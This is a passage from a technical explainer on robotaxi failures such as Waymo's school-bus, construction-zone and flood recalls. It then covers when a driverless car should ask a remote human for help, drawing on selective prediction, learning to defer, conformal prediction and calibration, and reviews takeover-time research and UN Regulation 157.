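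On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a new investigation into whether the update was adequate and what caused the later violations. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the agency's opening document. The total is confidential, but if it includes the roughly 25 incidents that the Austin and Atlanta schools had recorded by that date, more than 25 others must have followed the update.

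Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, although part of the period was the summer holiday and police do not witness every violation. The number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be better evidence. In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many such encounters each vehicle had had.

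### Construction zones and closed lanes

On freeways in Phoenix, Waymos failed to recognize closures. They drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Road crews had planned the closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have kept its cars away without needing them to read the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures and its response to them.

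On 18 May, seven more Waymos entered lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause would be a conflict of priorities, as with the school buses. A closed lane may contain no traffic, so a planner trying to avoid a hazard in an open lane may give the closed one a good score. The cones prevent that only if the software treats a row of them as a barrier, rather than as separate small obstacles with drivable gaps between them.

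Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days, which fits the earlier point that errors cluster in a fleet whose cars run much the same software.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Even so, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The June update did not solve the problem across the fleet, though it may have helped the cars that received it. It covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall, 26E086, also covers the sixth.

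California then barred Waymo from its freeways. Rivers reports that state DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The ban took effect in the week of 9 November, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide on 18 November. Its cars were still off freeways at the end of the month, when Rivers reported that the company had no other remedy.

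A lack of collisions is less reassuring when robotaxis drive in closed lanes than elsewhere. Workers behind a line of cones may stand with their backs to traffic or step into the lane because they expect nobody to drive there. A robotaxi that enters the lane may still avoid them, but it removes the protection that the closure was supposed to give.

### The rolling roadblock

In another incident before the ban, a Waymo in California tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, also called a traffic break. During a traffic break, a police car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes of a freeway. Drivers stay behind it, which leaves an empty stretch of road ahead where crews can remove debris or deal with a crash. Rivers writes that the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. This happened the day after three Waymos drove into a construction zone.

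Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, and his first one confused him. But he slowed down and stayed back without needing a specific rule, because it was obvious that the officer swerving in front of him with lights flashing didn't want him to pass.

When a police car weaves across a freeway's lanes to hold traffic back, a self-driving car's planner detects a slow vehicle with empty road beyond it. Overtaking such a vehicle is legal and sensible on most freeways. Only the police car's movement shows that the road is closed. At any given moment it may be in one lane with the others free, so the software has to track the weaving for several seconds and infer its purpose to recognise the roadblock.

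The June update might not have helped. It improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described this improvement only for cases where the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A rule never to pass a police car with its lights on could leave robotaxis stuck behind emergency vehicles parked in the lane, as Cruise's cars once were.

### Flooded roads

The floodwater recall, 26E026, could pass for another recognition failure, but the car did detect the water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It identified the water as possibly too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). (The location comes from Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), which also reports that nobody was hurt.)

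Slowing down is a good response to many uncertain hazards. If a dark patch ahead might be debris, a slower car has more time to identify it and does less damage if it hits something, since halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. But if the patch might be floodwater, the car has to stop short of it or turn back, because driving slowly still takes it into water that is just as deep.

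Most water on a road is harmless, but cameras and lidar can generally detect only its surface, not its depth. A car that stopped for every large puddle would block traffic throughout a rainstorm. Waymo instead kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. In its May 2026 letter, NHTSA listed the permanent remedy as still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

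### Working out who goes first

Sometimes no officer, sign or signal settles who should go, and the people involved have to work it out between them. In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) studied how self-driving cars handle this, using videos uploaded by members of the public. The videos showed Waymo cars and Teslas running Full Self-Driving, a system that a human driver supervises. The researchers looked closely at how each road user moved in individual encounters and how the others responded.

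They identified five elements of movement that drivers use to communicate: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers can combine these to make an offer, accept one or show urgency. For example, a driver who slows early and leaves a large gap is offering to let someone in. The self-driving cars often produced such signals by accident, and failed to respond to the signals they received.

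In one encounter, a family is waiting beside a residential street when a self-driving car approaches. The adults wave it on, but it stops. After a while the family takes this as an offer to go first and begins to cross, but the car starts to move and they have to step back. Within seconds, the car fails both to proceed when waved on and to yield to people who are crossing.

More caution might not have prevented this, because the stop was part of the problem. The software may stop as a safe default while it predicts what the people will do, but they take a car stopped in front of them to be giving way. A car that is going to continue should therefore keep rolling slowly, and one that has stopped for pedestrians should stay stopped until they have crossed or clearly declined again.

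The study is good evidence of how these misunderstandings unfold, but not of how common they are, because people tend to upload the rides on which something odd happens. The videos also predate Waymo's shift to more assertive driving, which may have made unnecessary stops rarer without making the cars better at understanding a hand wave.

Robotaxis can also block each other, as in the San Francisco standoff around an Amazon van. In October 2026, three robotaxis got into a standoff on a narrow street in Austin. When a street has room for only one car, one of them has to reverse or pull into a gap. Two human drivers usually settle this with a wave or a flash of the headlights.

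Two cars with identical software have a further difficulty, because they may keep making the same choice. Suppose they meet head-on beside a gap that either could use, and in each round each car moves with probability *p*. The standoff ends when exactly one of them moves, which has a probability of

2*p*(1 − *p*).

If each car has a 5% chance of moving in each round, the standoff lasts about 10.5 rounds on average. At 50%, it lasts two. If both cars always wait or both always move, it never ends. Raising the chance of moving therefore shortens the standoff only up to 50%, and beyond that lengthens it. The cars need a way to behave differently from each other. Cars from one company could agree by radio on which should give way, but that would not help when one of the drivers is human.

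### Why changing the level of caution cannot fix both errors

A stopped school bus resembles a double-parked van. It stands in a traffic lane with its lights flashing while people get on or off, often with empty road ahead. In the earlier worked example, flashing hazard lights and thirty seconds without movement put the probability that a vehicle was double-parked at 98%. If software counted the bus's red lights as hazard lights, it would reach the same figure for the bus. It would correctly predict that the bus was going to stay for a while, but the car has to wait however long that takes instead of going around, as it could with a van.

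Road markings do not reliably separate the two cases either. In footage of Atlanta's school bus incidents, Waymos crossed a double yellow line at least three times, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Herger blamed a double line for keeping 23 Waymos behind the van on Brannan Street.

Suppose the car passes a stopped vehicle only when the software's confidence that it may pass is above a set threshold. The software is 90% confident that it may pass a van, which is right, and 95% confident that it may pass a school bus, which is wrong. With the threshold at 92%, the car waits behind the van and drives past the bus. Lowering the threshold to 85% gets the car past the van, but it still passes the bus. Raising it to 97% makes the car wait behind both. No threshold gets both right while the software is more confident about the bus than about the van.

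More specific rules create a similar conflict. Engineers could require a car that has stopped for an officer or a school bus to stay until it detects a signal that it may go, such as a wave or the stop arm folding in. That rule would have kept the Waymo still on 8 May, and it would prevent a brief false alarm from sending a car past a bus. But if a car followed the same rule behind a double-parked van, it would wait for the whole delivery, because no signal would come until the driver returned.

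A time limit on waiting would eventually get the car past the van, but it could also send the car past a school bus that takes a long time to load. The incidents the NTSB is investigating include one on 14 January 2026 that involved a bus on a special-needs route, where boarding can take several minutes. A car can use both rules only if its software first identifies which kind of stop it is in, and if the software gets this wrong, the car will apply the wrong rule.

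## When the car should ask a human

A self-driving car that cannot tell why the vehicle ahead has stopped can ask a person, who may recognise a school bus or a furniture delivery at a glance. But each question takes up someone's time and usually holds up the street, so the car should ask only when the answer is likely to be useful enough to justify both.

### Comparing the costs

Let *p* be the probability that the car's own choice is wrong, *q* the probability that the human's answer is wrong, *C* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of asking. If the car acts alone, the expected cost is *pC*. If it asks, the expected cost is *qC* + *c*, because the human can be wrong too. Asking therefore pays when

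(*p* − *q*)*C* > *c*.

Suppose an error causes a loss of 10,000 units, asking causes a loss of 30, and the human gets one answer in 200 wrong, so *q* is 0.005. The expected loss from asking is then 80 units, 50 from the risk of a wrong answer and 30 from the question itself. The car should ask when *p* exceeds 0.008, or 0.8%. If *p* is 2%, acting alone has an expected loss of 200 units, so asking reduces the loss by 120. If *p* is 0.5%, the car is as reliable as the human and shouldn't ask, even if asking causes no loss.

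The threshold for asking depends on which mistake the car might be making. If wrongly passing a queue carries a penalty of 10,000 units and wrongly staying behind a parked van carries a penalty of 500, the threshold is 0.8% for the first mistake and 6.5% for the second. A car inclined to pass should therefore ask much more readily than one inclined to stay, at least until the penalty for waiting becomes large.

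### Waiting as a third choice

The car can also wait and gather more evidence while the queue behind it grows. If one vehicle arrives every ten seconds, the total delay after *t* seconds, including the car's own, is

*t* + *t*²/20 vehicle-seconds.

That is 75 vehicle-seconds after half a minute, 240 after a minute and 840 after two minutes.

In the earlier example of a van whose hazard lights are hidden from view, every ten seconds of stillness doubles the odds that it is double-parked. Suppose each vehicle-second of delay adds a penalty of 0.1 units. On an empty street, the car's best plan without help is to wait about 160 seconds and then pass. The delay and the remaining risk of error carry a total penalty of 17 units, far less than the 80 for asking. If a vehicle arrives behind the car every ten seconds, the best wait without help is about two minutes and the penalty is 106 units, so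 the car should ask straight away.

Some planners already treat waiting as an explicit option. The planner in *Efficient Hybrid Hard--Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) can postpone a decision when another road user is within nine metres and the probabilities of that road user's two most likely movements differ by less than 0.25. It does so only if a separate safety check finds a steering and acceleration command that keeps enough clearance. Each postponement lasts a tenth of a second, so a car behind a van would still need to track its total wait.

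The car can also ask for help while it waits. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its cars resolve most of their requests themselves before a human responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. By asking early, the car loses almost nothing if the van drives off and gets an answer sooner if it stays.

### Selective prediction

Researchers have studied versions of this choice since the 1950s. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes selective prediction, in which a model withholds its answer when it is too likely to be wrong and passes the case to a person, a stronger model or further data collection. The classic version assigns a fixed penalty to each withheld answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.03 for withholding, the model should answer only when it is at least 97% confident. That rule gives the lowest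 expected penalty if the model's probabilities are correct, but it does not account for how accurate the human is.

*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) applies selective prediction to a system that monitors a vehicle's driver. The system accepts a fast model's answer if its estimated reliability is high enough. Otherwise, it issues a warning or consults a slower model. The paper sets separate penalties for missing an unsafe driver, for other errors, for withholding an answer and for delay, then chooses the threshold that does best on separate data. A robotaxi company could choose a threshold for asking a human in the same way, but it would need to set a penalty for blocking a street.

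### Learning to defer

If a human would do even worse than the car, the car's uncertainty is a poor reason to ask for help. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a melanoma detector that is bad at recognising unpigmented tumours but should answer anyway, because the doctor using it is worse at recognising them. They call their approach learning to defer, and prove that ordinary selective prediction is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same for every example.

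The same thing could happen on a street. Suppose the car judges gaps in oncoming traffic correctly 95% of the time, and a remote assistant watching video is right 90% of the time. If the car asks for help whenever it is less than 98% sure, it will hand these judgements to someone who makes more mistakes. The opposite may be true of an officer's hand signal, where the car is fairly confident but the human is much better at reading it.

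Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train one network to make both decisions. They treat "ask" as an extra answer the network can give. During training, the network earns credit for putting a high score on the correct answer, and also for putting a high score on "ask" in the examples that the human got right. If the human is right 99.5% of the time in some situation and the car's best answer is right 98% of the time, the ideal scores are

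0.995 ÷ 1.995 = 0.499 for asking and 0.98 ÷ 1.995 = 0.491 for acting,

so the car asks. Engineers can add a price for asking, which turns this into the comparison of costs above.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that their training method leads to the best possible rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. The data must be independent examples, each with a human decision, drawn from the same mix of situations the system will later face. The proof therefore doesn't cover new kinds of situations.

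It also assumes that the human stays equally reliable. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If a tired remote assistant's error rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.8% to 2.3%. The paper's system tracks the human's recent right and wrong answers and defers less when they get worse. It beat standard methods on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but only in tests with simulated humans. A robotaxi company would also have to find out which of its assistants' answers were wrong, and it may never discover a wrong answer that causes no incident.

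Some recent work applies the idea to moving machines. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving network hands control to an expert controller when the danger it predicts passes an adjustable threshold, then learns from what the expert did. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to decide when to ask, using records of whether earlier help had been useful. The robot raised fewer unnecessary alerts and explored more efficiently, and novice supervisors did better while experts did no worse. Predicting whether help will be useful is closer to what a robotaxi needs than measuring uncertainty alone.

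### Asking when several actions remain plausible

Conformal prediction produces a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot controlled by a language model should ask:

1. The model lists possible actions and gives each a score.
2. Beforehand, the researchers collect about 400 situations with known right answers and record the score that the model gave each right answer.
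3. They set a cutoff that, for a 90% target, roughly 90% of those right answers exceed.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action that scores above the cutoff. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

A car behind a van might score "pass" at 0.70, "wait" at 0.25 and "take another route" at 0.05. With a cutoff of 0.2, both passing and waiting remain, so the car asks a human. With a cutoff of 0.3, only passing remains, so the car passes.

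The robot is guaranteed to complete at least the target share of its tasks, even if the model's scores are poor. The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the 400, the robot perceives its surroundings correctly and carries out the chosen action, and the human answers correctly. With a poorer model, the robot asks more questions. In a kitchen task, it asked in 67% of cases with one language model and 86% with a weaker one.

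In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials with human help and 38% without, but it asked for help on 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A driverless taxi could not ask nearly that often.

A more serious problem for driving is that the guarantee covers the average over all situations. The car can still meet a 99% target if an officer is directing traffic in 1% of situations and it gets every one of those wrong. Engineers could calibrate each kind of situation separately, but they would need at least 373 examples of each to be 95% confident of an error rate below 0.8%, according to a formula in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026). In the earlier illustration with 100,000 kinds of rare event, a fleet met each kind about once in 25 weeks, so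 collecting 373 examples of one kind would take almost 180 years.

The size of the set is also a poor measure of what is at stake. If "wait" and "take another route" both remain, either is probably acceptable, so the car has little reason to ask. The answer matters much more when the options are "wait" and "pass" and the vehicle ahead might be a school bus. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the link between these guarantees and a decision-maker's goals is unclear.

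*SafePath* (2025) applies conformal prediction to navigation by language models. *A Unified Perspective* applies it to forecasts of where vehicles will be in six seconds, made by a predictor that assumes constant speed and direction. Each forecast was a circle meant to contain the vehicle's true position 90% of the time. The circles met that target when the test vehicles resembled the calibration ones, but after calibration on vehicles driving straight, they contained only 66.9% of turning vehicles. Moving from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference, so a new city may matter less than a new manoeuvre. Corrections restored the 90%, but they enlarged the circle's radius from 20 metres to between 30 and 37, and engineers had to specify in advance how different the new situations might be.

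### Confident mistakes

All of these methods can fail when the car is wrong but confident. Suppose the true *p* is 0.2 and the software's estimate is 0.001. The software calculates an expected loss of 10 units for acting alone and 80 for asking, so the car goes, although the true expected loss from going is 2,000.

One such mistake wastes 1,920 units, as much as 24 unnecessary questions in situations where the car would certainly have been right. If just 4% of the situations that the software rates at 0.001 have a true risk of 0.2, and the rest carry no risk, asking every time wastes no more than never asking. The asking rule therefore depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. The robotaxis that drove between cones into closed freeway lanes may have underestimated *p*, since a car that treats the gap as an ordinary lane has no reason to ask.

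Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. About 60% of the predictions it makes with 60% confidence should be correct, as *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) explains. Engineers check calibration by grouping predictions by confidence and counting the errors in each group.

That check can miss errors concentrated in the cases that matter. If the software gives each of 10,000 decisions a 0.001 chance of being wrong and ten turn out to be wrong, its calibration looks perfect. But if eight of the ten errors were among just 40 decisions involving school buses, the car is wrong 20% of the time at school buses and almost never elsewhere.

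Human answers don't automatically expose such mistakes, because the company gets them only when the car asks. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) calls this selectively observed feedback. A car that never asks about school buses would never get a correction from an assistant. The company could have people review a random sample of the car's confident decisions afterwards, when nobody is waiting for the answer.

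### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Calibration usually gets worse in unfamiliar scenes. A network learns which patterns go with correct answers in its training data, but those patterns may go with different answers in a new setting. A typical classifier also divides all its confidence among the categories it was trained on, so an object outside those categories can still get a high score as a van.

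*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) measured the effect with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A safety predictor's AUROC fell from 0.944 on familiar images to 0.676 on dark ones. Its own confidence was little better than guessing at identifying the altered images, with an AUROC of 0.543 at best. The calibration error fell from 27.0 to 11.2 after a correction based on a separate measure of how unusual the input was, but 11.2 is still large for a rule whose threshold is 0.8%.

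The most direct way to detect an unfamiliar scene is to compare the network's internal description of it with descriptions from training. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether such novelty scores predict failure in VAD, the driving network mentioned earlier. It counted a planned path as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it hit something that the human's path did not. The novelty scores were almost useless, at 0.500 and 0.526. An unfamiliar scene isn't always harder to drive through than a familiar-looking one. Scores of this kind did better for a network that maps lanes, at up to 0.729.

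A monitor trained on examples of failure did much better, with an AUROC of 0.900. It used only the car's motion, navigation command and planned path, and adding VAD's internal data didn't clearly improve the result. Excluding the 20% of moments it rated riskiest lowered the failure rate from 31.4% to 17.1%.

Even then, the remaining rate is 21 times the 0.8% threshold. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because many of these failures would be harmless on the road. A car can end up two metres from the human driver's position just by driving a little slower. The monitor also appeared very good at predicting when the planned path would head in the wrong direction, but on sharp curves it did little better than chance. It seems to have learned mostly that turns are harder than straight roads, and a car that asked for help on that basis would often send its assistants ordinary turns.

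Another approach accumulates evidence over time, so that a run of slightly odd forecasting errors triggers an alarm even if no single error would. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.95 when the detector was given information about the kind of change to expect. Without that information, the AUROC fell to 0.895 and the average delay before detection rose from 8.2 time steps to 12.4.

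### How the threshold changes with the street

So far *c* has been fixed at 30, but it depends on how long the answer takes and what happens in the meantime. Suppose an assistant's time costs 29 units per question and each vehicle-second of delay again costs 0.1. With the same values for *q* and *C*, the thresholds are:

| Situation | Cost of asking | Ask when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Empty street, answer in 10 seconds | 30 | 0.8% |
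| Empty street, answer in 2 minutes | 41 | 0.9% |
| A vehicle arriving every 10 seconds, answer in 2 minutes | 113 | 1.6% |
| The same street, answer in 5 minutes | 509 | 5.6% |
| Stopped in a fast lane with a 2% chance of a crash costing 10,000, answer in 10 seconds | 230 | 2.8% |

The connection adds little to the wait. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Most of the wait probably comes from finding a free assistant and giving that person time to understand the scene. When many cars ask at once, they all wait longer, so a threshold for asking that suits a normal day can be much too low in an emergency.

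Waymo has had to revise a threshold of this kind. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights in a day, and requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was adjusting them to the size of its fleet. That is reasonable when requests can overwhelm the assistants, but it is safe only if the cars are as reliable at dark junctions as their software estimates.

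The right threshold also depends on whose delay the company counts. With a five-minute response on the busier street, the threshold is 5.6% if the company counts everyone's delay, but 1.1% if it counts only its own car's. At any *p* between the two, a company using the lower threshold has its car stop and ask even though acting alone would be better overall, and most of the delay falls on the vehicles behind it. Some of those may be other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that robotaxis blocked one another during the power cut, and warned that treating each car as independent could make such gridlock hard to clear.

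If the car can pull over to the kerb before it asks, the threshold also falls to 1.1%, but this time because nobody is stuck behind it, so the car can be cautious. But stopping does not always make a car safe or harmless. In many of the incidents that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews, first responders had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system themselves. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) therefore ties remote operation to whether the car can stop itself safely where it needs help.

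A moving car has to ask early. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car travelling at 30 mph covers about 134 metres while it waits, so it must slow down or stop unless it detects the problem from further away. A car behind a double-parked van has already stopped, and it should ask before it pulls out, because a 6.6-second pass would be over before the answer arrived.

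## Handing control to a person in the driver's seat

Handing control to the driver works well when a Level 2 or Level 3 car has stopped behind a double-parked van. The driver can look up, take half a minute to work out what the van is doing and steer around it, with delay the only consequence. Handing over a moving car is much harder, because the car may reach the problem before the driver has understood it.

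### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same difficulty in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer did the routine work and a person took over when something went wrong. Designers who think the operator is unreliable automate everything they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest part of the job.

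Automation also takes away the practice a person needs to take over well. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. Someone who has watched an automated process for months may handle it like a beginner. But takeovers usually happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than usual.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once has no time to do that and must decide with very little information.

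Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Most owners of a partly automated car still drive by hand on some trips, so their steering and braking skills probably fade less than a chemical plant operator's skills. But a driver who has been reading for ten minutes knows as little about what has been happening on the road as the operator does about the plant.

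### The steps of a takeover

Taking over a moving car involves six steps:

1. Notice the takeover request, usually a sound and a symbol on the dashboard.
2. Look up at the road.
3. Understand the scene, including the traffic behind and alongside.
4. Decide whether to brake, steer or carry on.
5. Act.
6. Regain steady control of the car.

Drivers usually look up within about a second and have their hands on the wheel within about two. Understanding the scene takes longer. It is also harder to measure, because a driver can brake or steer without understanding much of it.

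In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested how much warning drivers need. They put 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator on a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The drivers did a visual task on a screen while the automation drove, and the researchers had told them the system was flawless. The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing a crash in their lane, and a tone signalled them to take over. Half had five seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had seven. Another group drove the same road by hand and got no tone.

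With five seconds' warning, drivers first braked after 2.1 seconds on average, and with seven, after 3.1. They therefore spent about half of the extra two seconds deciding and had the other half for the manoeuvre.

Drivers taking over from the car swerved or braked harder than people driving by hand, even when they had seven seconds' warning and the manual drivers had five. With five seconds, the strongest acceleration averaged 6.8 metres per second squared for drivers taking over and 2.9 for manual drivers. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8. Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, and the middle lane was clear only because the researchers had kept it clear.

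Only 28 automated and 13 manual drivers remained after exclusions, and the difference in acceleration between the two warning times could be due to chance. The gap between automated and manual driving is more convincing because it appeared at both warning times.

### How long until the driver is steady

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) tracked drivers for a minute after the automation switched off. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, the car drove itself along a motorway at up to 70 mph. It returned control every six minutes on one trip, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

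On both trips, drivers made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds. The corrections then rose sharply, and steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. The lack of early corrections is easy to mistake for good control because the car held its lane well at first, though the driver was doing little to keep it there.

Drivers did better when control came back on schedule. When the system switched off because they had looked away, their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. (The paper reports results for 37 of its 46 participants but also says that 12 had missing data, which would leave 34. The discrepancy is unlikely to change the main finding.)

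Drivers also vary widely in how long they need to take over. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over in non-urgent situations, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who had been reading were slower and varied more. Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should plan for the full range instead of the average.

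A calculation with invented figures supports them. Suppose that under two handover designs, half of all drivers take over within three seconds, and the times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. If one driver in 20 takes longer than 5.8 seconds under the first design, about one in 760 takes longer than ten. If one in 20 takes longer than eight seconds under the second, about one in 45 takes longer than ten. The median time is the same under both designs, but the second leaves the car without a driver at ten seconds about 17 times as often.

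### What 129 studies found

The largest review, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, though averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take control. A visual task on a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds, so much of the delay seems to come from holding something. Within an experiment, drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. In a few studies, they took over about 1.4 seconds faster when the alert included a sound or vibration than when it was only visual. Age made no consistent difference.

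Drivers also took over 1.35 seconds more slowly in conditions that gave them more time before the hazard. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they feel they need to. The driver who took 25.7 seconds may have been able to respond sooner but felt no need to.

The average is a limited guide to safety because it measures the time to the driver's first action, however clumsy. It also often leaves out drivers who never responded, which makes it too low. Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot show how much warning is safe, since the crashes will come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

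The studies give very different answers depending on what they count as having taken over:

| What the researchers measured | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First action, average of 129 studies (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.7 seconds | 98 metres |
| First braking with seven seconds' warning (Gold and colleagues) | 3.1 seconds | 112 metres |
| Taking over without urgency (Eriksson and Stanton) | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds | 69 to 928 metres |
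| Steady steering (Merat and colleagues) | 35 to 40 seconds | 1,264 to 1,444 metres |

A company could cite the first row to claim that its drivers are ready in under three seconds, but in the last row they are still settling down more than a kilometre further on. A driver whose steering is unsteady may still be able to avoid a stopped lorry, and most of Gold's drivers did avoid the crash. But a driver in this state has little spare capacity to deal with a second problem.

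### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. A simulator cannot hurt anyone, which may make drivers less quick to respond.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 people in a simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla Model S on English motorways. None of the takeovers was urgent. The median takeover took 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 on the road, and the slowest took 25.75 seconds in the simulator and 15.41 on the road.

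This suggests that drivers are faster in real cars, but the conditions differed in other ways. The simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also done extra training, had a safety driver beside them, and knew they were responsible for a real car at 70 mph.

Eriksson and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two sets of times and conclude that simulators show the direction and relative size of effects well. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they sorted both sets from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and any two lists sorted this way will tend to correlate. The result shows that the times had similarly shaped distributions, but it cannot show that someone slow in a simulator is also slow on the road.

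Practice helps on real roads too. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, 20 people rode through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area in a car that appeared to drive itself, and were free to do other things during the ride. They took over faster as they gained experience. None of these road tests measured an emergency, so the evidence on sudden hazards comes almost entirely from simulators. In an experiment summarised by iMotions, which sells software for behavioural research, few drivers who had been watching a video coped with a hazard when they had two seconds to take over, but most coped when they had five or eight.

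### The ten-second rule

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. They may run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A double-parked van on a city street is therefore outside their operational design domain. The nearest equivalents on a motorway are roadworks, a broken-down vehicle or a load that has fallen off a truck.

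When the system reaches its limits, it must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The rest follows a timetable:

- **At the request:** the car keeps driving itself, and any film or game on its built-in screens stops.
- **Within 4 seconds:** the warning becomes more insistent.
- **After 10 seconds at the earliest:** if the driver has not responded, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, with its hazard lights on and normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
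- **Once stopped:** the system switches off, and the car stays where it is until someone drives it away.

In ten seconds, a car covers about 167 metres at 60 km/h and about 361 metres at 130 km/h. If it holds its speed for those ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h and another 163 metres from 130 km/h, for totals of about 200 and 524 metres.

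For events known in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, the regulation requires a request early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. A map can provide half a kilometre of notice, but sensors may provide less. Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects an unexpected obstacle 200 metres ahead. It will reach the obstacle in 5.5 seconds, so it cannot give the driver ten seconds' notice without slowing down. It can still stop in about 130 metres by braking at 5 metres per second squared.

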